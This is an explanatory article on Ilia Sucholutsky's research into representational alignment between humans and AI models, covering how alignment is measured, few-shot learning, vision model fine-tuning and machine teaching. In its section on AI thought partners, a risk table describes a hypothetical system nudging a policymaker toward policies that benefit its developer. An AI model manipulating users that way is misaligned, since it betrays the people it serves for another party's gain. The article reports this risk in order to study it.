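# Ilia Sucholutsky on representational alignment between humans and machines

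## Who is Ilia Sucholutsky, and what does he mean by representational alignment?

Ilia Sucholutsky is a computer scientist at Purdue University who studies whether AI systems represent the world as people do, and what follows from that. This agreement is called representational alignment. The idea is older than his work, as psychologists and neuroscientists have been comparing the representations of different people, animals and models for decades. Sucholutsky and his co-authors, especially the Princeton cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, have argued that an AI model that represents things as people do can learn from fewer examples and is better able to learn what people value.

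In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) introduce the idea with an imaginary meeting between a 16th-century alchemist and a 21st-century chemist. The two live in the same physical world and both know its materials intimately. Yet the alchemist would probably learn little from watching the chemist demonstrate a reaction, and the two would struggle to explain to each other what they care about. The alchemist lacks the right inductive biases, the assumptions a learner uses to fill in what the examples leave open.

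The gap shows when the chemist and the alchemist are asked whether the rusting of iron is more like charcoal burning or salt dissolving in water. The chemist will pick charcoal, because iron and charcoal both combine with oxygen. The alchemist, who has never heard of oxygen and goes by appearances, might well pick salt, because rusting and dissolving both involve water and neither produces flame or smoke. If they both then see charcoal burn fiercely in a jar of some unknown gas, the chemist will suspect that the gas does something to iron too, but the alchemist will have no reason to think so.

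### Representations, behaviour and values

A representation is the internal state that a person or a model forms in response to an input. When a neural network processes a photograph, its representation is a pattern of activations, which is a long list of numbers. A person's representation is harder to observe, so psychologists usually infer it indirectly, for instance by asking how alike two things seem. Representational alignment is the degree to which the internal representations of two systems agree. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to any two systems that process information, including two brains or two models. Sucholutsky and Griffiths use it more narrowly, for a model and a group of people who respond to the same stimuli.

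Behavioural alignment is agreement between the outputs or choices of two systems, regardless of how they work internally. Value alignment is the goal of building AI systems that act according to human values. In AI safety, "alignment" without an adjective usually means value alignment, so readers can easily think these papers claim more than they do. A "human-aligned" model in the 2023 paper is an image classifier whose representations resemble people's, and it need not have values at all.

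Two systems can behave the same way but have different internal representations, as two sorting algorithms show. Given the list 5, 2, 4, 1, insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those it has already handled. The list becomes 2, 5, 4, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 1, then 1, 2, 4, 5. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and then combines them, so the list becomes 2, 5, 4, 1, then 2, 5, 1, 4, then 1, 2, 4, 5. The two algorithms give the same output for every list of numbers, so nobody who sees only the outputs could tell them apart. An unusual condition, such as stopping both after two steps, turns the internal difference into a difference in behaviour, because insertion sort then returns 2, 4, 5, 1 and merge sort returns 2, 5, 1, 4.

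Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which object-recognition models that performed better often agreed less with human similarity judgments. They also warn that higher representational alignment does not always bring better performance or more human-like behaviour. Alignment, performance and behaviour therefore have to be measured separately.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths call a shared way of representing the world "a precursor to being able to express common values". The history of medicine offers some support for this claim. Physicians once gave mercury to patients with syphilis. They wanted their patients to recover, as modern doctors do, but they harmed them because they misunderstood mercury. However, two chemists can agree on every property of a nerve agent and still disagree about whether anyone should make it. So shared representations may help a system to act on human values, and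 perhaps even to learn them, without giving it any reason to adopt them.

### From tiny datasets to shared representations

Sucholutsky came to representational alignment from statistics and the practical problem of having too little data. He completed his PhD at the University of Waterloo in Canada in 2021 under Matthias Schonlau, with a thesis titled *Learning From Almost No Data*. His CV also lists four years with StratumAI, where he adapted deep learning to very sparse three-dimensional data for the mining industry.

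The best-known result of the Waterloo years comes from *"Less Than One"-Shot Learning* (2021), in which he and Schonlau studied how a learner can acquire more categories than it has examples. The method uses soft labels, which spread an example over several categories instead of assigning it to one. Suppose there are two examples, one at each end of a line. The left one is 60% category A and 40% category C, and the right one is 60% B and 40% C. To classify a new point, the learner averages the two labels, giving the nearer example proportionally more weight. C scores 40% everywhere along the line. A falls steadily from 60% at the left end to zero at the right, dropping below 40% a third of the way along, and B does the same from the other end. C therefore has the highest score in the middle third, so the learner gets three categories from two examples, even though neither example is mainly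 C.

This works only if the learner places the two examples where the labeller does and measures distance along the line in the same way. Otherwise the boundaries land in the wrong places. A soft label is compressed information about similarity. A picture labelled 60% zebra, 30% horse and 10% tiger is closer to the zebras than to the horses, and closer to the horses than to the tigers. With fewer examples, the learner has to get more out of each comparison, and it depends more on sharing the labeller's sense of what resembles what.

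In July 2021 Sucholutsky became a postdoctoral researcher in Griffiths's laboratory at Princeton, which studies human cognition with computational methods. For part of that time he was also a research affiliate at MIT. In one of his first papers at Princeton, he, Maya Malaviya, Kerem Oktar and Griffiths studied whether people can do less-than-one-shot learning too. He also worked with Raja Marjieh and others on similarity judgments, which are ratings of how alike two items are. These are expensive to collect because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. A thousand pictures make 499,500 pairs. The researchers found that they could approximate people's ratings from verbal descriptions of the items, for example by having a language model compare the descriptions.

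That began as another way to get by on less human data. But once researchers can easily build a table of how similar people find a set of pictures, they can compare it with the same table for a neural network to see how far the two agree. The group went on to do this for hundreds of models.

The two lines of work met in the 2023 paper, which the lab's *Publications* page lists under both representational alignment and less-than-one-shot learning. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat teaching as a communication game in which a teacher describes a new object to a student, with each bit indicating which of two known objects it is closer to. The student interprets each bit within its own representation. Where that representation differs from the teacher's, some of the bits are wrong, and the student needs more of them to place the object. From this they derived a prediction about few-shot learning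 (learning a new category or task from a handful of examples) and tested it on 491 vision models. Models that agreed with people either closely or very little learned better than those in between.

He moved to the NYU Center for Data Science as a faculty fellow in September 2024. In August 2026, he joined Purdue as an assistant professor (Purdue CS, 2026).

### What he claims for it

The 2023 paper closes by calling representational alignment a "quantifiable and tangible route" to progress on the general problem of AI alignment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that researchers have found value alignment hard to formalise and have not agreed on a definition. Agreement between representations, by contrast, can be measured, even for abstract subjects. But the part of a problem that is easy to measure may not be the part that matters most. Sucholutsky and Griffiths present their claim about AI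 alignment as a belief, and their experiments, which are all on images, do not test it.

They also acknowledge that human-like representations are sometimes the wrong target. People don't have good intuitions about how proteins fold, so a model for that task should match the physics instead. A model that matches people closely may also pick up their social biases. And the experiments average over a large group of people, so the result may not resemble any one of them.

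In a short programme statement from 2024, *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe representational alignment as one of the main factors that govern communication between any two systems that form representations, whether humans, animals, robots or communities. If two agents represent things alike, they can better understand each other's decisions and predict each other's actions, which affects how well they cooperate or compete. For value alignment, they write, representational alignment "is a prerequisite". This is a much stronger claim than the 2023 paper's finding that human-like representations are often sufficient, but not necessary, for learning from few examples. If the stronger claim is right, no system that represents the world very differently from humans could be aligned with human values, however well it behaved in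 tests. Sucholutsky and Griffiths base the claim on case studies by Sucholutsky and various colleagues, so it is only as reliable as those studies.

Sucholutsky has also put a good deal of work into turning the subject into a field. In their 2023 framework paper, published in a journal in 2025, Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers study the same thing under different names and duplicate one another's efforts. He co-organised the Re-Align workshops on representational alignment at the 2024, 2025 and 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. His co-organisers for the first workshop were Erin Grant, Jascha Achterberg, Katherine Hermann and Lukas Muttenthaler.

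### Thought partners

Sucholutsky leads the AI Thought Partner Lab at Purdue. According to *Ilia Sucholutsky*, a biography from CERIAS, the university's information-security research centre, the lab's central question is how much an AI system must understand about a person, a pair or a group before it can work well with them. On his website, Sucholutsky describes the aim as systems that "learn & think with people rather than instead of people".

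The founding document is *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), which Katherine Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It distinguishes a thought partner from a tool, which only serves its user. According to the lab's page *Safe and trustworthy thought partners*, partnership requires beliefs about the other party and a shared product of thought. A programming assistant that completes a line of code can be a useful tool without any model of the programmer. To work as a partner, it would have to reason about what the programmer is trying to build and notice when a request doesn't match that intention.

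Such partners also carry risks. In *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships*, a preprint with Sucholutsky as last author, Oktar, Collins and colleagues (2025) sort these risks by scale and by whether they come from the system's performance or from how people use it.

| Scale | The system performs badly | People use it badly |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | It steers a doctor towards diseases that are common worldwide but rare locally | After a misdiagnosis, nobody can say whether the doctor or the system is to blame |
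| One user over time | It nudges a policymaker towards policies that benefit its developer | A doctor who always relies on it loses the skill of forming a diagnosis |
| Society | An outage disrupts the central banks that depend on it | Officials who all use the same model write policies that miss local needs |

In the preprint, Oktar and colleagues propose but do not test remedies, including regular practice at thinking alone, records of who contributed what, and competition among developers so that no single system shapes everyone's opinions. Four of the seven later wrote *Risks of Artificial Thought Partners* with Griffiths. Sucholutsky's curriculum vitae lists that paper as in press at *ACM AI Letters* in 2026.

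In the preprint's only clause on representational alignment, Oktar and colleagues say they want partners that align with users' "representations and intentions, rather than merely converging with their judgments". As in the sorting example, a doctor and a system may agree on today's diagnosis for different reasons, and so they will disagree about some later patient. This kind of alignment is also harder to achieve than anything in the 2023 experiments, because a partner has to match the particular person it is working with, while those experiments measured agreement with a crowd.

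The lab still calls representational alignment its "theoretical anchor" on its page *Alignment between human and AI minds*, and *Applied thought partnership* describes a use for it in education, where machine teachers that match a learner's representations give better hints. But fewer of the lab's recent publications carry that label. Its publication list puts four items from 2023, five from 2024 and one from 2025 under representational alignment. The four papers listed for 2026 are all under thought partners instead.

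## How can agreement between human and machine representations be measured and increased?

In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Sucholutsky and 32 co-authors tried to give researchers a common framework for describing how agreement is measured and increased. Sucholutsky and Lukas Muttenthaler are equal first authors. The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in October 2025, with the same framework in both versions.

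A recent machine-learning method for connecting a model of images to a model of text is one example of the duplicated effort criticized in the paper. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that the method amounts to linear regression, which neuroscientists already use to connect brain recordings to models.

The framework divides a typical study into five components. The authors illustrate them with an experiment in which a macaque and a person look at the same images.

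| Component | In the macaque experiment |
|---|---|
| Data | A collection of scene images |
| Systems | The monkey and the person, whose full brain activity nobody can observe |
| Measurements | Electrode recordings from the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a visual area, and fMRI scans of the same area in the person |
| Embeddings | For each of them, a table of how different the activity patterns are for every pair of images |
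| Alignment function | A score for how well the two tables agree, such as a correlation |

Electrode recordings from a monkey and brain scans of a person produce different kinds of numbers, and researchers don't know which neurons in one correspond to which in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets around this by using a table for each brain that records how similar its responses to each pair of images are. Both tables have one row and one column per image, so researchers can compare them cell by cell. RSA can also compare a person with a neural network. The person's table can come from similarity judgments and the network's from its activations.

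Muttenthaler and colleagues also sort studies by objective, one of which is to measure how far two systems already agree. Jacoby and McDermott, for instance, had people in the United States and the Bolivian Amazon tap back short rhythms. The taps became the next rhythm to copy, and after about five rounds the rhythms had drifted towards those that people expect to hear. The researchers could then compare the two groups without asking for ratings.

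Other studies connect systems by placing their representations in a shared space. Hebart and colleagues asked people to pick the odd one out of three objects, and used 1.46 million of these choices to find 49 dimensions that explain how people compare 1,854 objects. The remaining studies try to increase alignment by changing at least one of the systems.

### A worked example with four items

Suppose a person and a model each rank the distances between a dog, a wolf, a cat and a van, from the closest pair (1) to the furthest (6).

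| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 2 |
| Dog and cat | 2 | 1 |
| Wolf and cat | 3 | 3 |
| Dog and van | 4 | 4 |
| Cat and van | 5 | 5 |
| Wolf and van | 6 | 6 |

Researchers often compare such tables with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here two pairs are off by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

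Another score is the share of triplet questions on which the person and the model agree. A triplet question asks whether item A is closer to B or to C. Four items give 12 questions, because any item can be A and the other three form three pairs. The person and the model disagree only about whether the dog is closer to the wolf or to the cat, so they agree on 11 of the 12, or 92%.

In many experiments, people instead see three items and pick the odd one out. The four items make four such sets. Given the dog, the wolf and the cat, the person picks the cat and the model picks the wolf, but both pick the van in the other three sets, so they agree 75% of the time. The same small disagreement gives scores of 0.94, 92% and 75% under different measures, so a score means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

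Each measure also leaves something out. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the distances, so it would still be 0.94 if the model put the van a hundred times further away. Triplets also ignore the size of the distances, and they never compare two pairs that have no item in common. Suppose a second model matches the person except that it ranks dog and van as the third-closest pair and wolf and cat as the fourth. It treats a dog and a van as more alike than a wolf and a cat, which is a much odder mistake than the first model's. Its Spearman correlation is also 0.94, but it gets all 12 triplets right.

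Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the values, so a person's ratings and a network's distances needn't be on the same scale. But this makes it a poor target for training. A small change to the model usually leaves the order unchanged, so the score can't be used to work out which way to adjust the model. Researchers who want to increase alignment therefore use measures that change smoothly as the model changes.

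### Problems with measuring alignment

The score depends heavily on which items the researchers choose. Without the van, the correlation between the same person and model is only 0.5, because most of their earlier agreement was that a van is not an animal. Larger sets of photographs can mislead more subtly, because an object's shape and surface texture usually go together in natural photographs, so a model that relies on texture can look similar to a person who relies on shape. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend mixing natural images with controlled ones and testing on categories not used in the original comparison. Researchers can also look for the images on which models disagree most and show those to people.

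Different measures can also give opposite results. In the framework paper's example, one system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another does the reverse. The two are identical under linear regression, which can give the rarer neurons more weight and recover both signals. They are very different under RSA, because signal A determines most of the distances in one system and signal B in the other. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar conflict in real data. Language models agreed fairly well with people when the researchers compared their judgments of sentences directly, but much less under RSA.

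Muttenthaler and colleagues advise using several measures and checking which conclusions hold under all of them. That is sensible, but it leaves open what to conclude when the measures conflict, which depends on the purpose. Regression can show whether the information is present, but finding out what a system will treat as similar requires the distances.

A harder problem is that most measures give more weight to larger differences in activity. A system may rely equally on two signals even though one changes its activations much less than the other. A measure based on distances will then mostly reflect the larger signal. The authors have no general solution. They say that one would require knowing how much each part of a representation matters to the system's computation, which is often what researchers are trying to find out.

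Some researchers doubt that minds work by forming representations. They explain intelligent behaviour by the continuous interaction between a creature and its surroundings. Brain responses also change with attention, context and repetition, so a single table of distances is at best a snapshot. Muttenthaler and colleagues answer pragmatically by counting internal responses as representations insofar as they play that role in behaviour. They also point to evidence that making a network's representations more human-like can help it generalise. If these improvements are real, they give researchers a reason to continue, even though they don't settle how minds work.

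### Two ways to increase alignment

The method that needs less computation leaves the model unchanged and learns a transformation of its output. Suppose the first model in the example separates the animals by wildness and by body shape. The wolf differs from the dog only in wildness, by two units, and the cat differs from the dog only in shape, by one unit. Multiplying every wildness value by 0.4 puts the wolf 0.8 units from the dog and leaves the cat one unit away, so the dog is now closer to the wolf than to the cat, as the person said.

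The other way is fine-tuning, in which researchers adjust the model's own parameters so that its representations better match the target. This can reorganise the model more deeply, but it requires access to the parameters and may damage what the model has already learned. Both methods require far less computation than training a model from scratch.

With either method, a perfect match on the training items can be meaningless. A flexible enough transformation can map almost any set of points onto any other, so a good fit may only show that the model has memorised those items. The match therefore needs to be tested on new items. If the correction to wildness captures something general, it should also move a lynx closer to the cat, even though the training items included no lynxes. Muttenthaler and colleagues say that researchers who fine-tune must test on held-out items, and should also either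 use few training examples or limit how far the parameters can move.

### Teaching vision models to pick the odd one out

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), a large study published in *Nature* in November 2025, used both methods. Sucholutsky was not a co-author.

Vision models are fairly good at fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, but worse at broad relationships. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of picking the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most of the models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

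The researchers had millions of human odd-one-out choices from a dataset called THINGS, but these covered only a few thousand images. Large models that train directly on so few images soon overfit and lose many of their earlier skills. The team therefore worked in three steps:

1. They froze a large vision model called SigLIP and learned a transformation of the form x′ = Wx + b, where x is the model's representation of an image. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling, so that images that had been neighbours mostly stayed neighbours. The result was a "teacher" that imitates human choices.
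2. They had the teacher judge millions of new triplets from about a million images. Each triplet had two images from one cluster and a third from another.
3. They fine-tuned other vision models, the "students", to give the same answers as the teacher. A second penalty discouraged the students' parameters from moving far from their starting values.

The training used probabilities instead of single right answers, much like the soft labels in Sucholutsky's earlier work. Three images form three pairs, and the method turns each pair's similarity into the probability that the pair is the most similar of the three. For example, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The teacher learned to match estimates of how uncertain people are about each choice, and the students learned to match the teacher.

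To test the students, the researchers collected new judgments from 473 people. On triplets from broadly different categories, the original models matched the majority's choice 36% to 57% of the time, which rose to 66% to 69% after fine-tuning. A single person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. The students could exceed that figure because they had learned from many people's pooled choices, whereas individuals have their own quirks.

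The gains were smaller for fine distinctions within a category, where the fine-tuned models scored between 59% and 63%. DINOv1 scored 62.9% both before and after fine-tuning. This fits the researchers' view that the models mainly lacked the broad structure.

The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On the broad triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Fine-tuning helped with ordinary tasks too. When the models had to learn each category from one labelled image, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

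The new judgments and datasets make memorisation an unlikely explanation. But the student models learned from another model's imitation of many people combined, not of any one person. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may vary between individuals and cultures, and that human judgments contain flaws that a technical system may be better off without.

### Do larger models become more human-like on their own?

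If models became more human-like as they grew, this kind of correction might soon be unnecessary. The evidence suggests that larger models do tend to be more human-like, but size may not be the main reason.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Each model answered 35,000 triplet questions about 128 everyday objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. The researchers turned the answers into a map of the objects and compared it with a map built from human choices. Larger models tended to agree more with people, and the correlation between size and alignment was 0.45.

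However, larger models also differ in other ways. When the researchers considered all the factors together, the number of parameters explained nothing extra. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests. GPT-5.4, which scores far higher on a standard reasoning benchmark than the open models, was less aligned with people than some of them. These are correlations across existing models, so they don't prove that instruction tuning causes the difference.

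Some of the apparent effect of model size may also come from the measures. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied the claim that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow, and found two sources of inflated scores. Some popular measures give higher scores to models with more dimensions, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

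Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They repeated this many times and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still agreed about which items are close neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. The study compares models with each other and not with people, but the result resembles the weakness in vision models, which also handled close relationships better than broad ones. The effect of width shouldn't explain the correlation Studdiford and colleagues found, because they gave every model a map with the same 30 dimensions.

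The same concern applies to brain data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which larger language models' advantage in predicting brain activity shrank or reversed once the researchers controlled for the number of dimensions.

Increasing model size also seems to improve agreement more in some areas than others. According to *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), larger language models come closer to people on aspects of meaning related to time and perception, but size helps less with emotion, social understanding and the causes of events. Among vision systems, the effect of size also depends on the kind of model. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) reports that larger image generators tended to agree more with people about how natural altered pictures look. For models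 that only encode images, size made little difference on one of the two tests, which involved lighting.

The broadest recent comparison, *CogGym* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026, with Sucholutsky as a co-author), tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 psychology experiments. Larger and newer models matched people's answers better. On text experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. The models improved much more slowly on these experiments than on mathematics and coding. *CogGym* measures behavioural alignment, so even a perfect score would not show that the models represent the situations as people do.

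### How much agreement is enough?

None of these scores comes with a threshold for success. In *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, Mastrogiovanni (2026) argues that the threshold depends on the task. In his example, two robots wait for a moving object to reach a hand-off point. One estimates the object's distance and speed, and the other directly estimates how long it will take to arrive. They can compare their estimates by converting them to arrival times.

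Suppose one robot predicts that an object will arrive at second 5 and another predicts second 3. Comparing these estimates shows only that they differ by two seconds, as would comparing estimates of 6 and 4. Knowing the difference is enough if the robots only need to move at the same time, because one can adjust to the other, but not if they must meet the object when it arrives. Two robots that both predict its arrival ten seconds too late will miss it even though they agree perfectly.

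One more observation solves the problem. If the first robot detects the object passing a landmark and calculates that it will arrive at second 6, the robot can infer that its own estimate was one second early. The other robot's estimate was two seconds earlier than that, so it was three seconds early.

Mastrogiovanni turns this into a stopping rule, under which two agents agree enough once all the possibilities they still can't tell apart lead to the same result for the task. He also derives the minimum number of extra measurements they need. It equals the number of independent changes to their estimates that would affect the result without showing up in their comparison. Moving together requires no extra measurements, and meeting the object requires one.

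The paper is purely theoretical and assumes that the agents can already translate their representations into comparable terms. It also considers one task at a time. A general-purpose AI system would need to share more of people's distinctions than any single task requires, because a difference that is harmless in one task may matter in another.

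## Do human-like representations help a model learn and teach?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths base their 2023 theory on a communication game in which a teacher uses triplets to tell a student where a new object belongs.

Suppose the new object is a lynx, and Alice first answers that it is closer to the cat than to the dog. Bob can then rule out every position nearer to the dog, and each further answer narrows the possibilities. An earlier result by Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak applies when Alice and Bob represent everything alike. The number of answers Bob needs then grows at least in proportion to d log n, where n is the number of objects he already knows and d is the number of dimensions along which they vary. With 1,024 known objects and two dimensions, that is about 2 × log₂ 1,024, or 20 answers.

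Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat differences between Alice's and Bob's representations as noise on a telephone line, which flips a share e of her one-bit answers. Information theory gives the capacity of such a line, which is the amount of useful information in each bit:

C = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Bob needs at least 1/C times as many answers as he would with perfect agreement.

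| Share of answers flipped (e) | Capacity (C) | Answers needed, as a multiple | If perfect agreement takes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 1.9 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 8.4 | 168 |
| 0.45 | 0.007 | 138 | about 2,770 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 1.9 | 38 |

The last row is surprising. If Bob knows that 90% of Alice's answers are wrong for him, he can reverse all of them and be right 90% of the time. At 50%, he can't learn anything from her answers, because each is as likely to be wrong as right. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, in which students with very high or very low alignment need fewer answers to learn than those in between.

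The game also covers ordinary labels because each label amounts to a set of triplets, as Sucholutsky and Griffiths explain in their 2024 programme statement. A student who needs fewer triplets should therefore need fewer labelled examples.

The derivation simplifies by treating disagreements as random, but real ones usually follow a pattern. A model that relies too heavily on backgrounds will misplace the lynx whenever it stands in snow, and a student who learned that pattern could easily correct for it. The theorem also compares only minimums. A student who needs at least 38 answers could still end up needing more than one who needs at least 168, if the first student uses the answers poorly.

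### The test on 491 vision models

To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 publicly available vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. They scored each model's alignment using Spearman's correlation, triplet agreement and Pearson's correlation, which also accounts for the size of the differences in similarity.

They then measured few-shot learning on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its representations, with one to 80 labelled examples per category. Models that do well on ImageNet, the standard image-classification test, tend to do well on other tests too, so the researchers controlled for ImageNet accuracy when calculating correlations.

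To look for a U-shape, they took each model's distance from the average alignment, in standard deviations, and squared it. A model two standard deviations above or below the average scores 4. If models at the extremes learn better than those in the middle, this score should rise with few-shot accuracy, and it did. With Pearson's correlation as the measure, the score accounted for about 20% of the variation in accuracy after one example per category, or a correlation of roughly 0.45.

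The effect was weaker on greyscale pictures of clothing and weaker still on handwritten digits. The people had judged photographs of animals, furniture and similar things, so agreement with their judgments seems to matter most for learning about pictures like those.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths also tested the models on three sets of unusual images. The table gives average accuracy for three groups of five models, chosen by their Pearson correlation with people.

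| Test images | Most aligned | Closest to average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These gaps exaggerate the role of alignment because the averages don't account for ImageNet accuracy, which by itself correlates at 0.81 to 0.86 with accuracy on these three sets. Once the researchers controlled for ImageNet accuracy, the squared alignment scores correlated at only 0.15 to 0.24 with accuracy on the three sets, so they explained at most about 6% of the remaining variation.

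Groups of five are also small enough for one family of models to dominate. All four BEiT models had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so they could make up most of the bottom group. *Words are all you need?* (Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues, 2022), a study that Sucholutsky co-led, had compared 569 image models with people on three of the same picture sets. It found a correlation of just 0.26 between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people, and had already noted that BEiT stood out for its high accuracy and low agreement.

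### Are the two curves the same?

The U-shape in the theory and the one in the data have different centres, although Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that their experiments confirm the theory. In the theory, the worst possible student agrees with the teacher on 50% of triplets, which is what guessing would produce. Students on the left side of the U agree less often than that, so they would reverse people's judgments, treating a wolf as more like a van than like a dog. In the experiment, the centre is the average alignment of the 491 models.

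The two centres would coincide if the average model agreed with people on about half of the triplets. Sucholutsky and Griffiths plot the models' scores but don't state the average. An appendix describes some older, weaker models as having "alignment near 0.5", without specifying the measure. If this means triplet agreement, the average may be close to the theory's worst point. If it means a correlation, the average is well above that point, which is a correlation of zero. For normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.5 means that the model and people agree on about two comparisons in three.

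Evidence from other models favours the second reading. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tested nine vision models on human odd-one-out choices. Before any training on human judgments, the models matched people 48% of the time, while guessing would match 33%. If the 491 models are similar, even the least aligned of them probably agree with people slightly more often than chance, and very few reverse people's judgments. The theory predicts that models close to chance should be the worst learners, but in the experiment the least aligned models did better than average ones. So the two curves are probably different, and the theory doesn't explain the left side of the observed one.

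A second mismatch is that Bob benefits from very low alignment only because he knows to reverse Alice's answers, whereas the classifiers in the experiment received ordinary labels, with no information about how the model's representation differed from people's.

A simpler explanation is that a model can organise images well without organising them as people do. A model can learn the category "banjo" from one picture more easily if it puts all banjos close together and everything else far away. It matters little whether the banjos are nearer to the lions or to the cars. BEiT may have a representation like this, which would explain how it can learn quickly even though it represents similarity differently from people.

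### What happens when researchers change a model's alignment?

The 491 models also differed in design, size and training data, which the researchers observed but did not control. For example, models that were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet tended to have higher alignment and better few-shot learning, and the extra data could have caused both.

Studies that alter a model's alignment offer better evidence. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found that simply pushing models towards human similarity judgments made them worse at other tasks, because it disrupted the fine distinctions they had already learned. The team then developed a method that changes how broad groups of images relate to one another but preserves the relations between closely similar images. This method considerably improved few-shot learning and the detection of anomalous images. Muttenthaler, Greff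 and colleagues used a similar safeguard in their larger *Nature* study and also found gains in most of their one-example tests.

These results support the right side of the U-shape, where more alignment helps. They also show that how researchers increase alignment matters as much as the amount. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (2024) adds that models learn different things from different kinds of human judgment. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), earlier work suggests that alignment helps models retrieve similar images but may make them worse at classification.

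Matching people's similarity judgments may not make a model learn as people do, either. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* used representations from many models to predict how people generalise in learning tasks. Three sets of representations that other researchers had made more human-like did not consistently improve these predictions.

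Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that, because of the U-shape, raising a model's alignment from low to medium could make it worse, so a developer who can't reach high alignment might do better to avoid alignment altogether. This advice only holds if low alignment itself helps the models on the left of the U. If BEiT learns quickly for some other reason, a developer who makes a different model less human-like shouldn't expect the same benefit. Nobody in these studies tested this by deliberately lowering a model's alignment.

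### Tasks that people represent badly

All of this assumes that people's way of representing the world suits the task. CIFAR-100 easily meets that condition, since people invented its categories and can recognise them at a glance. Sucholutsky and Griffiths list drug design and social network analysis, along with protein folding, as areas where people's representations don't suit the task.

The same thing can happen with familiar objects. Many people would judge a dolphin to be more like a shark than a cow. A model that shared this judgment would need only a few examples to learn which animals live in the sea, but it would struggle to learn which animals can catch a disease that affects only mammals. A zoologist's representation, or one based on genetics, would work better for that task. The alchemist in the 2023 paper's opening example is also human, and a model that matched his representation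 perfectly would learn chemistry as slowly as he does.

### Machines as teachers

In the vision study, models learned from labels that people provided. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) studies machines as teachers, with both simulated and human students. The final version appeared in the proceedings of a 2025 workshop on AI in education. This study controls alignment directly, which the vision study did not, so it can show that alignment causes a difference in learning.

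The researchers built a task in which items sit on a grid, with similar items close together. The teacher knows every item's category and reveals one example from each. The student then labels the rest. They reduce alignment by swapping items on the teacher's grid, and they make the teacher less knowledgeable by giving it some wrong labels.

A row of six items shows why alignment matters. On the student's grid, items 1, 2 and 3 belong to category A and items 4, 5 and 6 to category B. A well-aligned teacher reveals the labels of items 2 and 5, the middle item of each category. If the student gives every other item the label of its nearest example, it labels them all correctly. Now suppose the teacher sees the items in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5. It picks 3 and 6, because those are in the middle on its own grid. The student then wrongly puts item 4 in category A, because on its grid 4 is closer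 to 3 than to 6. The teacher knew every label and gave the correct ones, so the error came from its choice of examples.

Sucholutsky and colleagues first simulated this with students that always copy the label of the nearest example. Better alignment always helped unless the teacher made too many errors, and a teacher with some wrong labels could outperform a perfectly accurate but less aligned one. Very low alignment brought no improvement, because shuffling the teacher's grid scrambles its choices instead of reversing them, which leaves the student no simple way to compensate.

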